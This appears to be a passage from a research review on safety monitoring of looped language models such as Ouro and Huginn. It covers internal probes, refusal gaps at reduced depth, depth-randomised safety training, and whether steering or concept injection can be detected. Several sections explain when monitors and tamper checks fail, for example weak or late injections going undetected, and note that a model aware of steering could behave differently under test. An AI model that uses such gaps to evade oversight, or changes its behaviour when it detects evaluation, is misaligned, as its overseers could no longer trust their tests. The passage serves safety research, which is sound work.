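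The probe that was best on complete responses did not give the best early warning. The text monitor, Qwen3Guard, was more accurate than any probe and gave earlier warnings, though it flagged more safe responses than the rolling probe. The probes' main advantage is that they need little additional computation, because they reuse states that the model has already computed. Qwen3Guard needs about 760,000 times as much additional computation as the rolling probe.

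A monitor's false-alarm rate can also change on new data. Guan and colleagues set the averaging probe to flag 5% of safe responses in a calibration set, but it flagged 19% of safe responses in the test set. The text monitor, calibrated the same way, flagged 5.6%. An early alarm is therefore hard to evaluate without the monitor's actual false-alarm rate.

Reading only the latest token also works poorly for written reasoning. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used probes on seven ordinary reasoning models to predict whether the final response would be harmful. Taking the strongest activation over all tokens gave an average AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.720 for the last token alone. The single-token score changed by an average of 0.26 between neighbouring tokens. Combining readings from a looped model's iterations might also help, although the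 failed majority votes suggest that a simple combination may not be enough.

An internal monitor would be most valuable when reasoning looks safe but leads to a harmful response, because a monitor that reads only the reasoning should miss the problem. Such mismatches occurred in 3 to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The probes of Chrabąszcz and colleagues caught roughly 40% of these mismatches at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

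### Monitors compared with the model's own behaviour

A monitor meant to catch requests that a model wrongly accepts has to detect something that the model's refusals don't already reveal. Mishra and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of models on prompts that one refused and the other answered. A monitor score that depends only on the prompt cannot match both models' decisions, and a score that does match them is largely a readout of whether each model is about to refuse.

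At the end of the request, Latent Guard was nearly independent of the model's decision, as a check on the model should be. But in 13 of 15 models, it caught fewer harmful prompts than the model's own refusals did. It also ranked prompts worse than a classifier that only counts words and word pairs, with a median AUROC of 0.62 against 0.75. The word classifier had 20 times as many training examples, but giving Latent Guard the same number raised its score only to 0.65.

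Latent Guard outperformed the models' own refusals in 12 models when it was read just before the reply, but its score at that point followed the model's decision. Part of the gain came from Mishra and colleagues identifying refusals by searching for set phrases. Of 135 sampled replies to harmful prompts that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or cautious replies, or refusals that used different wording.

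The pattern held across 38 combinations of probe, training set and reading position. Combinations that closely followed the model's decision caught 4 to 10 percentage points more harmful prompts than the refusals did, while the independent ones gained at most 3. The pattern also held across layers. Readings taken just before the reply were independent of the decision in the first 40% of the layers, and the advantage over the refusals appeared only at the depth where this independence ended. In these models, a monitor therefore had to wait for a better reading until the decision was largely formed.

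The one exception was that probes trained on 500 or more examples of each kind were much better than the refusals at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones that contained an alarming word or two. But with the threshold set for those prompts, a linear probe at the end of the request flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 4% for the refusals.

A probe's apparent usefulness also depends on the baseline. In *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), probes beat a detector of refusal phrases by about 0.4 in AUROC. Compared with the best text-based safety classifier for each task, they scored 0.018 higher at recognising harmful requests and 0.010 lower at predicting unsafe responses. The researchers chose both the probes and the classifiers after seeing the results, so neither small difference is reliable.

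In a separate experiment, they trained a probe directly to predict whether the response would be safe. Using only the prompt, it reached an AUROC of 0.983 on Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.973 among harmful requests alone. On three other models it scored between 0.889 and 0.938. A monitor can therefore predict an unsafe response quite well before the model writes the first word. This is consistent with the findings of Mishra and colleagues, since a probe trained on responses should follow the model's decision. A monitor can use the probe to stop a response that the model is about to give, but the probe doesn't provide an independent measure of whether the request is harmful.

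All these comparisons with refusals and text classifiers used ordinary transformers. A looped model gives a monitor more places to read, and the useful ones would be those where the monitor can already detect harm but the decision to refuse or comply is not yet fixed.

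## Why looped models recognise harm before they refuse it

Ouro's hidden state separates harmful from harmless requests almost as well after the first loop as after the fourth. Yet if the model has to answer after the first loop, it often helps with the harmful ones. Azizi and colleagues measured both and also tried to steer the models towards refusal, so their study is the one case that covers reading, steering and safety behaviour by depth in the same models.

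The experiments varied depth by stopping the model after one, two, three or four loops on every token and having it answer from the state reached so far, with the weights unchanged. A company might use fewer loops to save money. These runs test early stopping, so they do not show what an intervention at loop 1 would do in a full run. The probe results also apply to a full run, because its state after loop 1 is identical.

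### The refusal gap

A model could appear safe by refusing everything. Azizi and colleagues therefore compared refusals on two kinds of request:

refusal gap = P(refuse | harmful) − P(refuse | harmless)

The gap is zero for a model that refuses every prompt or none. The test used 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from public test sets, including 100 of each kind matched by topic. A safety classifier and a search for common refusal phrases labelled the answers. The probes were trained on the state at the last prompt token, using 150 prompts of each kind. The last column gives accuracy on GSM8K.

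| Model | Loops run | Probe AUROC | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Refusal gap | Maths solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 1 | 0.960 | 66% | 40% | +0.264 | 43% |
| | 2 | 0.981 | 72% | 15% | +0.565 | 70% |
| | 4 | 0.982 | 89% | 15% | +0.737 | 78% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 0.967 | 31% | 17% | +0.133 | 31% |
| | 2 | 0.987 | 71% | 6% | +0.644 | 69% |
| | 4 | 0.986 | 87% | 5% | +0.827 | 78% |
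| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 0.982 | 60% | 13% | +0.463 | 52% |
| | 2 | 0.988 | 86% | 6% | +0.801 | 78% |
| | 4 | 0.989 | 89% | 5% | +0.834 | 80% |

The two-loop setting matters most in practice because a company could plausibly use it. With two loops, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking keeps 89% of its maths accuracy, but the share of harmful requests it helps with rises from 3.8% to 20.5%.

Sometimes the recognition is visible in the text. When asked about insider trading, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking with one loop wrote in its reasoning that this was illegal, but still outlined the process. The probe scores are weaker evidence that the model represents harm itself, because the probe could partly be detecting wording. Azizi and colleagues did not compare it with a classifier given only the words, and some of the harmful prompts came from a test set with no harmless counterpart.

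### Broken text at one loop

A model run with few loops may write text that neither refuses nor helps. In one case, the safety classifier flagged an answer as harmful help although it ended in ".com" repeated about 180 times. Azizi and colleagues therefore discarded any answer in which more than 25% of three-word sequences repeated earlier ones, or more than 2% of neighbouring word pairs were the same word twice.

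The filter kept only 98 of 260 answers to harmful prompts from Ouro-1.4B-Thinking at one loop, so the gap of +0.133 has a rough 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.26, still far below +0.827. Filtering also reduced the measured drop from 0.86 to 0.69. For Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the filter kept 96% of the one-loop answers, so broken text cannot explain that model's decline.

In a second check, which used no generated text, Azizi and colleagues compared the probabilities of a fixed refusal and a sentence that begins to comply. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave the complying sentence the higher probability on 41% of harmful prompts with four loops and 77% with one. The number of loops barely affected this comparison on harmless prompts. Ouro-1.4B showed a smaller relative shift, and Ouro-2.6B-Thinking showed none.

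### Are more loops always safer?

Zhu and colleagues had earlier reported that Ouro's answers to 330 harmful requests became safer with more loops, even up to eight. They offered a different explanation, that with few loops the model may not yet be able to tell harmful questions from harmless ones. In a plot of Ouro-1.4B's states along their two main directions of variation, the two kinds of question moved further apart with more loops, and most unsafe answers came from questions near the boundary.

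The probe results count against this as the main explanation. A probe can use any direction in the state, including ones that a two-dimensional plot leaves out. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the probe misranked 3.3% of harmful–harmless pairs after one loop and 1.4% after four. That difference is real but seems far too small to explain a fall in refusals from 87% to 31%.

Safety also does not always improve steadily with each loop. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested the base Ouro models on four sets of plain harmful requests. The share of harmful answers after loops 1 to 4 was 26%, 39%, 27% and 24% in Ouro-1.4B, and 41%, 22%, 30% and 28% in Ouro-2.6B. The paper reports no filter for broken text, which may have made the smaller model look safer at loop 1. Broken text is less likely to explain the larger model's increase from loop 2 to loop 3. On prompts designed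 to get around refusals, harmful answers were generally more common at later loops than at the first.

### A refusal direction that settles late

Research on ordinary transformers suggests how a model could detect harm without refusing. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) reports that states in early layers already differ between malicious and normal requests, and that later layers turn this difference into the first words of a refusal or an agreement. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing its judgement of whether the instruction is harmful.

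Azizi and colleagues propose that information about harmfulness is available in Ouro after loop 1, but that the direction that produces refusal has not yet settled. For each loop, they computed a refusal direction as the difference between the average states for refused and answered prompts, and measured its cosine similarity with the full-depth direction. Separately, they added the full-depth direction to the state in one-loop runs.

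| Model | Cosine after loop 1 | Cosine after loop 2 | Refusal gap kept at one loop | One-loop gap before → after adding the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.412 | 0.801 | 36% | −0.100 → −0.050 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.486 | 0.910 | 16% | −0.170 → +0.220 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.842 | 0.965 | 56% | +0.350 → +0.370 |

Within each model, the direction settles as the refusal gap grows. The comparison between models is less convincing. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking has the highest cosine and keeps the most refusal, as the explanation predicts, but Ouro-1.4B-Thinking has a higher cosine than Ouro-1.4B and keeps less refusal. The cosine also depends on which prompts each average includes. If Azizi and colleagues sorted the prompts by the model's refusals at each loop, a low cosine could partly reflect a change in which prompts the model refused.

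Refusal at full depth depends on this direction, strongly in Ouro-1.4B and less in the other two models. Adding it at one loop restored selective refusal only in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, where refusals rose from 32% to 91% on harmful prompts and from 49% to 69% on harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same length moved the gap (harmful minus harmless refusal rate) from −0.170 to −0.050, so nearly a third of the improvement may have come from disturbing the state in any direction. In the other two models, refusals rose by similar amounts on both kinds of prompt. The starting gaps in this test are lower than in the main results, so the figures are not directly comparable.

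The mixed result is unsurprising, because the same vector added to every request carries no information about which requests are harmful. It can restore selective refusal only if the state already puts harmful requests closer to refusal than harmless ones. A more promising method might use the loop-1 probe to decide when to add the vector, but Azizi and colleagues did not test this. In a full run, the later loops might undo the vector's effect, as they did with many of Wang and Reid's concept swaps, or make the vector unnecessary by producing a refusal without it.

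### Is looping the cause?

Any model may get worse with less computation, so Azizi and colleagues removed layers from two ordinary 28-layer transformers. With only 7 layers left, Qwen3-1.7B wrote meaningless syllables. Milder cuts allow a fairer comparison. With two layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B kept 63% of its maths accuracy and 89% of its refusal gap, while Ouro-1.4B-Thinking with one loop kept 40% of its accuracy and 16% of its gap. Azizi and colleagues conclude that looped models lose refusal before ability, whereas ordinary models lose ability first.

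This comparison has several weaknesses. With two layers removed, only 35% of Qwen3's answers to harmful prompts passed the filter, and the refusal gap excludes broken answers while the maths score includes them. With one layer removed, 98% passed, but the difference between ability and refusal could be due to chance. Among the Ouro models, refusal fell significantly faster than maths accuracy only in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking.

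The order also depends on the task. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro-1.4B-Thinking solved 2% of a set of olympiad problems with one loop and 72% with four. With one loop, it kept only about 3% of its four-loop score, a smaller share than it kept of its refusal gap.

Ouro was also trained to predict the next token after every loop, whereas Qwen3 was not trained to work with missing layers. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) provides a closer comparison. It tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an ordinary transformer, with FlexiDepth, an add-on trained to let tokens skip some of the later layers. Maths accuracy fell from 70% to 66%, while unsafe responses on a set of harmful requests rose from 8% to 42%. Evidently, an ordinary model can also lose safety much faster than ability, although training the add-on may have contributed to the loss of safety.

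Recognising harm and refusing it can also be separate in models without loops. Li and Harris found that harmful intent was readable in earlier layers, while running or skipping a single later layer could still change whether the response was safe. In Qwen3-1.7B, Azizi and colleagues could read harm halfway through the layers with an AUROC of 0.975, but the refusal direction at that point had a cosine of only 0.115 with its final form. Ouro differs in that it can still write fluent answers when it stops early.

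### Choosing the number of loops at run time

Ouro's exit gate gave harmful and harmless prompts nearly the same number of loops, though giving harmful ones more might have prevented the problem. At the setting that exits earliest, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking averaged 2.44 loops on harmful prompts and 2.40 on harmless ones. The difference was at most 0.06 loops across all models and settings.

The gate still helped somewhat in Ouro-1.4B. At the setting that exits earliest, it kept a refusal gap of +0.703 with an average of 1.85 loops, compared with an estimated +0.466 for a fixed depth with the same compute. The gate may have used the extra loops on tokens where they were more useful. In the two Thinking models, it was never more than 0.03 better than a fixed depth.

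Choosing a depth for each request didn't help reliably either. Azizi and colleagues simulated a rule that knew whether each prompt was harmful and used one depth for harmful prompts and another for harmless ones. In Ouro-1.4B, this rule's gap ranged from 0.06 below to 0.11 above the gap at a fixed depth. A second simulation chose the best depth for each prompt after seeing the results, and reached a gap of +0.896 with an average of 1.52 loops. This figure exaggerates what is possible, because the simulation could pick from four answers to every prompt. If a model independently had a 50% chance of refusing a prompt at each depth, at least one of the four answers would be a refusal 94% of the time.

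A rule for skipping computation can lead to fewer unsafe responses if it is trained for safety as well as text quality. Li and Harris trained a router to choose which layers each token runs through, first to preserve text quality and then using judgements of whether complete responses were safe. The second stage reduced unsafe responses from 47% to 30% and, on another test, refusals of harmless prompts from 15% to 4%. The full model still gave fewer unsafe responses, at 8%. Ouro's gate was trained without such a safety signal.

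### Training at random depths

If refusal develops late because safety training applies only to the last loop, training earlier loops should help. Azizi and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro-1.4B on 1,200 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 1,200 ordinary examples. They trained only a small set of added weights and compared three ways of applying the training signal: to the last loop only, to all loops weighted by the exit gate's stopping probabilities, or to one random loop per example.

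| Training | Gap at one loop | Harmless refused at one loop | Gap at two loops | Gap at four loops | Harmless refused at four loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.264 | 40% | +0.565 | +0.737 | 15% |
| Last loop | +0.118 | 87% | +0.539 | +0.741 | 24% |
| Weighted by exit gate | +0.066 | 93% | +0.612 | +0.737 | 24% |
| Random loop | +0.399 | 59% | +0.701 | +0.797 | 18% |

All three methods reduced harmful help at one loop from 27% to below 1%. Training only the last loop did so by making the one-loop model refuse nearly everything. Random-loop training was more selective, but the one-loop model still refused 59% of harmless requests, so it would be of little use as an assistant. With two loops, it refused 28% of them, compared with 15% before training.

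The advantage held when Azizi and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds. The one-loop gap ranged from +0.371 to +0.520 with random-loop training and from +0.024 to +0.118 with last-loop training. They report no loss of maths accuracy at full depth, but they base this on one run. Across the three runs, accuracy averaged 75%, compared with 78% before training. With 120 problems per run, the test could easily miss a small loss. At one loop, accuracy fell from 43% to 29%.

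Wang and colleagues tried something similar without success. They averaged the training loss over all four loops:

L = ¼ (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃ + ℓ₄)

Choosing one loop at random gives the same objective on average, so the different outcomes must have another cause. Wang and colleagues trained on pairs of answers, rewarding the model for preferring the better one. When they averaged this objective over the four loops, harmful answers to plain requests were about 2 percentage points more common than when they trained only the last loop, in both Ouro sizes. This may be because both answers were unsafe in 44% of the pairs, so the training often rewarded one unsafe answer over another.

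Their more elaborate method, SafeBridge, adds safety labels and gives loops 2 to 4 their own small sets of adjustable weights. It reduced harmful answers at those loops to at most 1.5% of plain requests. Loop 1, which was not trained directly, still gave harmful answers to 15 to 17%. In Ouro-1.4B, SafeBridge refused 52% of harmless prompts at loop 2 but only 6% at loop 4. Their starting model, fine-tuned for safety at the last loop alone, refused 63% at loop 2 and 1% at loop 4. In both studies, safety training at the last loop caused indiscriminate refusals at an earlier one.

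Huginn's original training used a random number of iterations, but this did not make later safety training work at every depth. When Azizi and colleagues trained it to refuse at iteration 32, the model gave harmful help on 3% of harmful prompts with 32 iterations and 19% with four. Safety training at random iterations reduced the rate at four iterations to 4%. However, the refusal gap at four iterations was +0.379, compared with +0.453 after training only the last iteration, so Huginn gave less harmful help but refused less selectively.

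## Whether an intervention can be noticed

Safety researchers often steer a model as part of a test and assume that the model cannot detect the steering. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) points out that a model that can detect it could respond differently while being steered, which would undermine the test. Outside observers may also want to detect interventions, for example to learn whether someone has tampered with a deployed model. They may have access to the hidden states or only to the text. The model itself computes with the altered states but has no unaltered copy to compare them with.

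### Recomputing each iteration

An observer with the weights and a record of every state can check each iteration separately:

r(k) = h(k+1) − f(h(k), x)

In an untouched run, r(k) is zero at every iteration. If someone adds a vector d to the state after an iteration, r equals d at that point, then returns to zero at the next iteration because the block processes the altered state normally. The check therefore locates the change even if later iterations undo it, and it works equally well for early and late changes. This conclusion comes from reasoning about the update rule, not from an experiment.

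The record has to cover every token position, because attention mixes information across positions. In Huginn, x is the encoded prompt. The observer should recompute it from the text, because a tampered encoding would otherwise pass the check. An observer who reruns the model to fill in missing states also needs the same starting state, which is random in Huginn. Wang and Reid had to fix the random seed to make two Huginn runs match exactly.

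Rounding errors also limit the check. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026), a later study of models with a different architecture, found that the same computation could give scores about 0.2 apart depending on how the software ran it, enough to change a top token. The observer therefore has to allow some tolerance and would miss a push smaller than that tolerance. Such a push could still matter in a loop that amplifies small changes.

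Checking every iteration takes about as much computation as the original run. An observer who checks only one of Ouro's four loops, chosen at random, would catch a change at a single loop 25% of the time and a change at three loops 75% of the time. Repeating an intervention at more loops may help its effect last, but it also makes a spot check more likely to find it. The same method works for latent steps if the record includes the keys and values that each step stores.

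### With only the final state or the text

An observer who has only the final state can rerun the model and compare the two end states. The difference between them is what remains of the change after the later iterations. If the loop absorbs an early change, as the halving toy loop does, the change is hard to see but also has little effect, while a late or sustained change is easier to see and has more effect. These conclusions also come from reasoning rather than measurement.

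Without a reference run, the observer can only check whether the final state looks unusual, so an early change can have a large effect and still go unnoticed. In the tanh loop, an early push sends the state to the other resting point, which looks just as ordinary. The looped model that followed a chain of relations gave the new chain's endpoint after an early replacement, so its final state may also have looked like that of a normal run on a different question.

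Text gives an observer even less evidence of an intervention. Strong steering often produces broken or irrelevant text, but coherent, relevant text is only weak evidence that a model wasn't steered. At the highest strength that Fonseca Rivera and Africa used, 55% of answers from Qwen 2.5 32B were incoherent. After they trained models to detect steering, the models stayed fluent under the same steering but more often gave the wrong answer that the steering vector was meant to produce.

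### Concept injection in looped models

Researchers use concept injection, which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced in 2025, to test whether a model can notice a change to its own states. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) compute a steering vector for a concept such as bread, add it to the hidden state, tell the model that researchers may have injected a thought, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about. The test measures both detection, which means saying correctly whether there was an injection, and identification, which means naming the concept. A model's reports of injections are evidence of detection only if it rarely reports one in untouched runs.

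Wang and Reid tested whether Ouro and Huginn could identify an injected concept. They pushed the states at the tokens of the user's instruction along the concept's lens direction, asked the model what it was thinking of, and recorded the concept's rank among possible next tokens. They intervened at loops 2 to 4 in Ouro and in the last three lens windows in Huginn. At the highest strength, Ouro ranked the injected concept first in 31% of cases. In Huginn, none of the 97 concepts reached the top 100 at any strength. The best rank in Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, was 173.

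Their example of "lightning" shows how the rank changed with strength:

| Model | No injection | Strength 1 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B | 7,524 | 622 | 31 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 10,533 | 533 | 218 | 189 |
| Huginn | 15,969 | 3,935 | 3,422 | 3,151 |

Huginn's failure is surprising because it was the best of the three models at reporting a swapped word when it had already been about to say the original one. Wang and Reid propose that redirecting existing content is easier than putting new content into words, which depends on training the model's state to be readable at the end of every loop. Of the three, only Ouro was trained this way.

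The comparison includes only one model of each kind, so it cannot isolate the cause. Re-reading the prompt, rather than loop ends, could explain Huginn's result, since a fresh copy of the prompt might overwrite a concept that the prompt does not support.

The later study by Wang and Reid complicates their explanation. It tested three Mamba models, which carry a recurrent state from one token to the next, and Nemotron 3.5, which combines Mamba layers with attention. None of the four repeats its layers for each token, so none has loop ends to train. When Wang and Reid injected concepts into the recurrent state, Mamba-3 named 49 of 101 and Nemotron 93 of 99, but Mamba-2 named only 4 of 99 and Mamba-1 named none. When they injected concepts into the residual stream, all four models almost always failed to name them. A model can therefore name an injected concept without having readable loop ends,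 and its success depends heavily on where the concept is injected.

None of these experiments measured detection. The Mamba study even supplied the beginning of an answer that affirmed an injection. Ouro's 31% could result from ordinary steering, in which a push towards "lightning" makes the model output "lightning" without detecting a change. Huginn might detect a disturbance that it cannot identify.

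### How the depth of an injection affects detection

Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts at different layers of Gemma 3 27B, an ordinary transformer with 62 layers. The model detected injections most often when they were made in the middle layers. It identified the injected concept more often as the injection moved towards the late layers, in a test where the researchers wrote the start of its answer. Injecting "bread" in a late layer needs little further processing to produce the word, whereas detection requires later layers to register that the state does not fit its context.

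They traced detection to two groups of features in the feed-forward layers. The first group, which they call evidence carriers, is most common just after the injection layer, and different features respond to different concepts. These features suppress a second group in layers 45 to 61, called gates, which make the model answer "no" by default. With an injection at layer 37, the model reported a change in about 39% of cases, and it never did so in untouched runs. Restoring the gates to their values from an untouched run lowered detection to 10%, while identification fell only from 58% to 46%. Detection and identification therefore rely on largely different parts of the model.

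Training also affects detection. The base version of Gemma reported an injection in 42% of untouched runs, about as often as in altered ones. In a series of OLMo models, supervised fine-tuning did not make the models able to distinguish the two, but training on pairs of better and worse answers did. Wang and Reid tested Ouro after pretraining and again after supervised fine-tuning, so it may not have had the training that made detection possible in OLMo. If so, Ouro might be able to name an injected concept but unable to distinguish an altered run from an untouched one.

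A model may also have information about the change even when its detection rate is low. When Macar and colleagues removed Gemma's refusal direction, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 11% to 64%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. Refusal training seems to make the model deny having internal states in general.

Nobody has looked for a similar circuit in Ouro. If it has one, a change at loop 1 would pass through the relevant layers several more times, while a change near the end of loop 4 would leave too few layers to detect it. But the later loops might also remove the evidence before the answer, as they did with many edits.

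### Training a model to detect steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven ordinary models on 500 concepts to report when a concept had been injected. On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before fine-tuning, and named the concept in 71.2%, with no false alarms. Gemma 2 9B detected almost no injections at strengths below 1 but more than 90% at strength 2, so weak steering could still go undetected.

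They also trained and tested two of the models with injections at different depths:

| Injection depth | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 44%, with constant false alarms | 35% |
| 50% | 98% | 35% |
| 67% | 95% | 88% |
| 83% | 100% | 77% |

Early injections were the hardest to detect. Training may have moved the best depth for detection later than in Macar and colleagues' sweep, because it can make the last layers use a signal they would normally leave unused.

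In Gemma 2 9B, Fonseca Rivera and Africa tracked the difference between altered and unaltered states from the injection at layer 28 to the last layer, 41. They defined a shared detection direction as the average difference at layer 41 over the training concepts. For new concepts, the cosine between the difference and this direction rose gradually from about 0.2 to about 0.75, so vectors for different concepts turned towards the same direction as they passed through the later layers.

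To test whether this rotation matters, they skipped the layers in between and injected directly at layer 41. Adding the rotated vector predicted by a simple linear formula gave a detection probability of 0.503, almost the same as the 0.502 from the full run. Adding the original vector gave only 0.326, about the same as random noise. A late injection, even a large one, can therefore go undetected because too few layers remain to rotate it.

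The trained detector also mainly recognised directions similar to those it was trained on. Among vectors computed by other methods and matched in length, it detected 64 to 96% of those with a cosine of about 0.7 or more to its training vectors, but at most 9% of those with a cosine below 0.3. In a looped model, the vector for one behaviour can differ between loops, as Ouro's refusal direction does, so a detector trained on one loop's vector might miss another's.

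Training the models to detect steering did not help them resist it. On factual questions, steering towards a wrong answer succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often after the training, partly because the models no longer produced nonsense. Detection also differs from endogenous steering resistance, in which a model openly corrects an answer that has gone off topic. A looped model could likewise undo an edit through re-derivation without ever reporting it, or report an edit that still controls its answer.

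### What a report of an injection shows

One objection is that injections simply make models say "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that an injection in Llama-3.1-8B raised the score for "yes" by almost the same amount on questions about injected thoughts and on factual questions whose answer is no. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a weaker form of this effect in a much larger Qwen model. At one setting, the injected model claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands. It reported injections more often than it made such false claims at that setting, but at many other layers it was just as likely to say that a different model had been injected as to say that it had been injected itself.

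Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, designed a task that a model cannot solve through a bias towards answering "yes". They injected a concept at one of ten token positions, or at none, and asked the model which position had changed. Three models chose the right position in 44 to 66% of runs with an injection, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten. Injecting random vectors of the same length did not produce this result. The researchers had selected concepts that the models located well, so the rates for arbitrary concepts would probably be lower. One model named a position in 37% of runs without an injection.

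Even a correct report may reflect only a general sense that something is odd. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without altering the model's states. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these prompts as injections. When given "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell the two apart. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change can count as introspection even if it works by detecting anomalies. The disagreement matters less for a safety test, because a model could change its behaviour in response to a vague signal. But a model that cannot distinguish odd prompts from altered states would be an unreliable detector of tampering.

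An early change may be especially easy to mistake for input. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes injecting visual concepts into Gemma 3 27B while it processed a plain grey image. The model reported seeing concepts added at the image's tokens in layers 5 to 21, but not those added at layers 29 and 37. At every depth, it reported at most a few of the concepts as injected.

Ouro may have the same difficulty because its later loops receive only the state. If a thorough edit produced the same state as a different prompt, those loops could not distinguish the two. An edit to a single concept or position would leave inconsistencies that the model might detect. Huginn re-reads the prompt, so it could in principle compare the prompt with the state, but whether it does is unknown.

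Lederman and Mahowald also question whether models know what they have detected. When the Qwen model reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Stopping the injection before the model began its answer hardly changed detection, but for injections in the later layers, it made the model mention the right concept much less often. They conclude that the model detects an anomaly without access to its content and then guesses. If that is right, Wang and Reid's naming test reveals little about whether Ouro or Huginn can detect a change.

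An intervention can also influence a model without the model giving any useful report of it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injected pain states that altered behaviour and remained readable near the answer. The model could learn to name these states, but without that training its reports barely exceeded those in matched controls. An outside probe may therefore find an intervention that questioning the model would miss.

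### The missing experiment

No published study appears to vary the loop at which a concept is injected into a looped model and measure both the effect on the answer and the model's ability to detect the injection. A study of Ouro could inject the same concept at each loop separately and at several loops together, with untouched runs and misleading prompts as controls. Measuring both outcomes in the same trials would matter because an early injection leaves the model more computation in which to detect the change or undo it.
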